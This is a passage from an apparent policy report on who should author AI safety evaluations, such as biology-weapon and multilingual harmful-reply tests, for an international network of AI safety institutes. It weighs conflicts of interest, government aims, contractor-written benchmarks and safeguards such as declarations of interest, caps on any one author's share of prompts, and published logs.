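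Decision-makers first identify everyone capable of writing the test, then choose among them based on speed, independence and how easily their work can be checked. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, decision-makers should ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how soon.

The table applies the criteria to two tests. The biology column largely follows the researchers' own examples. The multilingual column extends their method to a kind of test they do not discuss.

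| Criterion | Help with biological weapons | Harmful replies in ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare specialists | Native speakers who know local law and slang |
| Secret information | Possibly, for advanced weapons | None |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Moderate |
| Need for an author who wants to prevent the harm | Very high | High for violent crime, lower for copyright |
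| Access to the model | Deep access for the most searching tests | Ordinary use |
| Cost | High for advanced tests, lower for simple ones | Mostly translation and human grading |
| Technical skill | High for advanced tests | Low |
| Ease of verification | Low if the tasks are secret | High for anyone who reads the language |

Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should themselves develop the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. For a biology test that covers only unclassified knowledge, they would instead have public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps also require AI companies to write verifiable tests.

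Many organisations could write the multilingual test, so the choice depends on independence. The criteria favour outside groups with public grants, or institutes that write the prompts for their own languages. A developer could still contribute, because any speaker of the language can spot a prompt that makes no sense or is far too easy. The Network's institutes instead took most of their prompts from Meta and MLCommons and translated them from English.

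A fluent reader can find bad prompts in a test but can't identify the ones that are missing. Biology tests are the hardest to check because they are secret, which excludes outside critics who might catch errors. They are also the tests that most need an independent author. A second institute with the right security clearance could review them.

The method gives no weights, so two ministries could apply it to the same test and reach different answers. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that it is not detailed enough to settle every decision. The memo lists each contributor's employer, and several worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute. Their advice to fund outside groups could bring money to Apollo Research and SecureBio, but it is still good advice where no secrets are involved.

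### What governments want from the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues count independence as an advantage of public institutes, which are independent of AI companies' profits but less so of their own governments. The US centre promises to advocate for American interests in the Network, in one line of a longer statement of aims. NIST says the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI as one of the centre's tasks.

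The centre also tests Chinese models. The slides report that, in tests with the centre's automated attack system, Chinese models were more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. The government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and the slides list no equivalent test of American models. The hijacking finding may well be correct, but it is the one an agency with these aims would hope for, so it would be more convincing if an institute elsewhere repeated the test.

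Other members want AI adopted too. The UK government describes public trust in AI as vital to adoption and links adoption to jobs and business opportunities. In their guidance, the Network's members give "confident adoption" as a reason for developing shared tests. A ministry responsible for both growth and testing has a reason to prefer results that do not frighten customers. But promoting adoption doesn't require reassuring results, because a buyer may trust a test more if some models fail it.

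Public institutes can depend on access as much as METR does. NIST's slides describe memoranda of understanding with leading laboratories that give the centre privileged access to models before and after release. The laboratories also waive their terms of service so that the centre can attack the safeguards. NPR writes of a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and AI companies. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements has the same problem, though a government has more ways to respond if a company refuses. The European Union's AI Act goes further by giving the AI Office legal power to demand access to general-purpose models.

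Institutes also borrow tests. The US centre has agreements with METR, Scale AI, SecureBio and others that can include access to their private benchmarks. More than 290 organisations belong to its AI consortium, whose founding members in 2024 included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Such agreements give the centre expertise it could not easily hire, but few outsiders can inspect a private benchmark for bias.

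#### A test written with a contractor

DualChem is the first benchmark from Scale AI's partnership with the US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it shows how the two sides can divide the work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI ran about 30 models on the benchmark. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually still answered it.

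Scale AI's head of policy says that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that only the government should draw policy conclusions from the results. This division protects the choice of risk and the final decision from the company's conflict of interest, but it gives less protection to the tasks, the metric and the scoring, in which Scale AI had a large part.

Meta owns part of Scale AI, so Scale AI had an interest in the scores if a Meta model was among the 30. FedScoop does not mention Meta's stake or name the models. Scale AI says the questions are held out, but this protects against training on them only if nobody who works for a developer can see them. The centre could clear this up by saying who has access to the questions.

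#### Comments on draft standards

Companies can also influence tests through the standards that govern them. NIST says its draft on automated benchmarks reflects the centre's experience working with leading American AI organisations. It gave the public 60 days to comment but did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may struggle to see who asked for which change. For a separate testing standard, NIST published all submissions, so outsiders can see that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted a clearer distinction between an evaluator's intent and the threats to a system, and more examples from particular industries.

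Neither request looks self-serving. In a draft standard on documentation, however, NIST reports strong support for standardisation from many parties, "most notably from industry". Companies have more staff to write such comments than most charities do, so an agency that counts requests may mistake a large number of industry comments for broad agreement. Civil society groups also comment. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined 17 other organisations in asking NIST to build civil rights into the benchmark guidance.

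#### National champions

A government may also care about a particular company. The multilingual exercise compared a French model with an American one, and both countries belong to the Network. If an institute helped to show that its country's best-known AI company had the weaker safeguards, the economics ministry might complain.

Vij and colleagues reduced that pressure by not disclosing which model earned which score, but this also hid any effect of Google's interest in AILuminate. Publishing the names after a fixed delay, say six months, would be a compromise, because newer models would usually have replaced the tested ones by then.

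### The case for public institutes

Despite these interests, a public institute is probably still the best author for a shared test. It has no model to sell and no contract to renew. Legislators, auditors and journalists can question its staff, but they can rarely question a company's engineers. In a group of ten, national interests also partly offset each other. American officials may want American models to do well, but officials from France or South Korea have no reason to help. Staff from several AI companies would share an interest in easy rules, whereas the Network's members mostly buy AI from abroad.

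Experience in other industries supports some government role in auditing. Thurnherr and colleagues cite nine case studies by Stein and others, in which governments, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. But too much government involvement could make auditing less efficient.

The main objections to government institutes writing the tests themselves are money and speed. Agencies are slow to hire rare specialists, and if a government cuts its institute's budget, a test that only the institute maintains may disappear. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want a range of outside authors, so that the tests don't depend on any single institute. Institutes could also negotiate access to models for these authors, to make them less dependent on developers.

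A public body can also host tests that others write. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which data owners submit private datasets with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests on its own closed system. Developers never see the data, and NIST publishes the scores with the models' names. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. Its design protects the data and the scoring, but the data owner still chooses the task. NIST describes itself as a neutral third party, which is fair between companies but harder to accept if an American model is competing with a Chinese one.

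### How three other bodies judge declared interests

Other public bodies already depend on experts with outside interests. Three useful models are the EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI, the groups that write guidelines for the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their main rules are in Article 68 of the AI Act, the WHO's *Handbook for Guideline Development* and the IPCC's conflict of interest policy of 2011.

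| Body | Who declares | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Every expert | The EU's AI Office | Experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Office manages other conflicts |
| WHO guideline groups | Every proposed member | WHO staff, with help from its ethics office | Full participation, exclusion from some decisions, or exclusion from the group |
| IPCC | Authors, review editors and elected officers | Working group leaders for authors, a special committee for officers | The person resolves the conflict or steps aside, with rare exceptions |

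The EU's rule would bar a Google engineer from the panel, even if she knew a great deal about jailbreaking. The WHO's approach could let her advise a group but keep her out of decisions that affect Google. The IPCC's exception might let her take part fully if her contribution was unique and the organisers could manage and disclose the conflict.

The EU's rule is the simplest to enforce but loses the most expertise. It is also the most relevant to test authors, because the panel's legal tasks include helping to develop benchmarks. The WHO's approach fits joint exercises better, because people who understand models' weaknesses have often worked on models. S. Sekine, for example, helped to write AnswerCarefully and apparently contributed to the multilingual exercise. Under the WHO's approach, he could have explained the Japanese prompts to the other institutes and left the room while they decided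 whether to use them.

The EU, the WHO and the IPCC differ in how much they show the public. The EU publishes its experts' declarations. The WHO publishes the names and short biographies of proposed members before they meet, so that outsiders can report a conflict a member forgot to declare, and it summarises declared interests in the finished guideline. The IPCC keeps its declaration forms confidential. The EU's practice seems best for joint tests, because much of the evidence about test authors has come from outsiders reading public documents.

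The IPCC also distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions. Under its policy, a scientist who firmly believes something but gains nothing from it has no conflict, although the IPCC tries to balance opinions within each author team. The Network could treat a safety group's worry about biological weapons the same way, and look for a second author with different worries instead of asking the group to recuse itself.

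All three sets of rules cover people who sit on a panel or write a report. When the Network downloads a test set, the test set's author doesn't join a panel and so never fills in a declaration form. The simplest way to adapt the rules would be to ask every organisation whose tasks enter an exercise for a declaration, and to let members with no tie to that organisation judge the declaration.

### Arrangements for joint exercises

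Six arrangements could protect different decisions in a joint exercise. The Network has used parts of some of them.

| Arrangement | Decision it protects | Main cost | In use by the Network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration for each test set | Which test sets to use | Some staff time, regular updates | No sign of it in the exercises' reports |
| A cap on one interested author's share | The mix of tasks within each harm | Writing or buying other tasks | No rule |
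| Items that governments hold | Wording, difficulty and early access | Secure storage, regular replacement | Canada's institute has suggested it |
| A rotating lead | Choice of software, judge and test sets | Lost experience, training | Leads have varied, with no published rule |
| Repeat runs by other members | Running and scoring the test | Computing power, human graders | In the pilot |
| Published logs | Grading and exclusions | Leaks of tasks and methods of attack | The guidance recommends keeping logs |

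A useful declaration of interests would list the authors and their employers, the funders, the test's owner, and anyone at a developer who saw the tasks early. It would also list any tested models the author might want to do well or badly. The entry for CyberSecEval in the multilingual exercise could state in two lines that Meta wrote and owns the test and that both tested models belong to its competitors. The institutes would have to update the entries before each exercise, because owners and funders can change.

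A declaration of interests would be most useful to the institutes for choosing what to check. They would have seen from the entry for CyberSecEval, for example, that they needed jailbreaking prompts from a second author.

A cap on an author's share of the test has to apply to each harm separately, because a cap on the whole test would miss an author who supplies most of the prompts on one harm. In the multilingual exercise, Meta supplied 36 per cent of all the prompts, which a 40 per cent cap would have allowed, but it supplied all 251 prompts on jailbreaking. To meet a 40 per cent cap on that harm without shrinking the test, the institutes would have needed to replace 151 of those prompts. The third exercise shows that such a cap is feasible where enough tests exist, because no test set supplied more than about 35 per cent of the tasks on either fraud or leaks.

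Authors could get round a cap by working through a consortium, so the institutes should count MLCommons' prompts as coming from a group with Google's and Meta's interests. A cap could also do harm if the only replacements are bad tasks. In that case it would be better to keep the interested author's tasks and report the scores on them separately.

**Government-held items.** The ISED post recommends keeping part of each test set private and says the Network's members are well suited to hold it. They could write new items to the same specification as a borrowed test and compare the results. Suppose an exercise compared two models, each with a true score of 80 per cent, on 400 items from an interested author and 400 from governments. The difference between one model's lead over the other on the first set and its lead on the second would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the exercise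 could detect a distortion of roughly 8 points. The privacy prompts in the multilingual exercise could have revealed only a distortion of about 20 points or more.

Secret test items do not stay secret for long once institutes use them on a company's servers, because the company receives every prompt. The institutes can ask the company not to keep the prompts, but they can seldom verify that it complied. They would therefore need new items for each exercise or have to run the model on their own computers, which is easy with an open model and usually impossible with a closed one. Kenya's team wrote ten tasks for the third exercise, so a member can write new items, but this does not show that the Network can keep hundreds of them secret.

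Rotating the lead among institutes would stop one government's habits or preferred toolkit from becoming the default. The Network could also bar an institute from leading an exercise that tests a model from its own country. That would often exclude the United States, whose companies make many of the leading models, and lose the experience of its staff. Letting two institutes lead together, with only one from a country whose model is being tested, would waste less of that experience.

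Members without the staff or equipment to run a large exercise would need help before their turn. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any joint exercise, so a rotation that starts with whichever members are ready would repeat the present pattern. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network, but that role does not determine who leads each test.

In the pilot, three institutes ran the same tests, which exposed differences in their software. Members could do this more cheaply by having a second institute repeat a random fifth of the work, the share that engineering colleges re-checked in Gujarat. The multilingual exercise used 699 prompts in ten languages on two models, so a fifth would have been about 2,800 responses. Finding a second institute with people who can grade answers in Telugu or Kiswahili may be harder than paying for the computing.

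In its guidance, the Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs of what the model received and answered, and of how the judge model graded the answers. If the institutes published such logs, outsiders could regrade the answers with a different judge or count technical failures differently. The logs would also need to name the models.

Publication would also give developers the tasks to train on and criminals working jailbreaks. The Canadian institute suggests a way to avoid this by distinguishing between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. The institutes could publish the logs for tasks that are already public and share the rest only with other members. Outsiders would have to trust the Network on the secret tasks, but at least ten governments could check each other's grading.

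These arrangements have little effect on which harms the members choose to test, especially when all the members share a preference. If every government wants its citizens to adopt AI, changing which government leads will not make them test for a harm that would embarrass them all. A public comment period on the list of harms would help, though it would add a couple of months. The coalition that EPIC joined has already asked NIST for benchmarks on housing and lending, which none of the three joint exercises covered.
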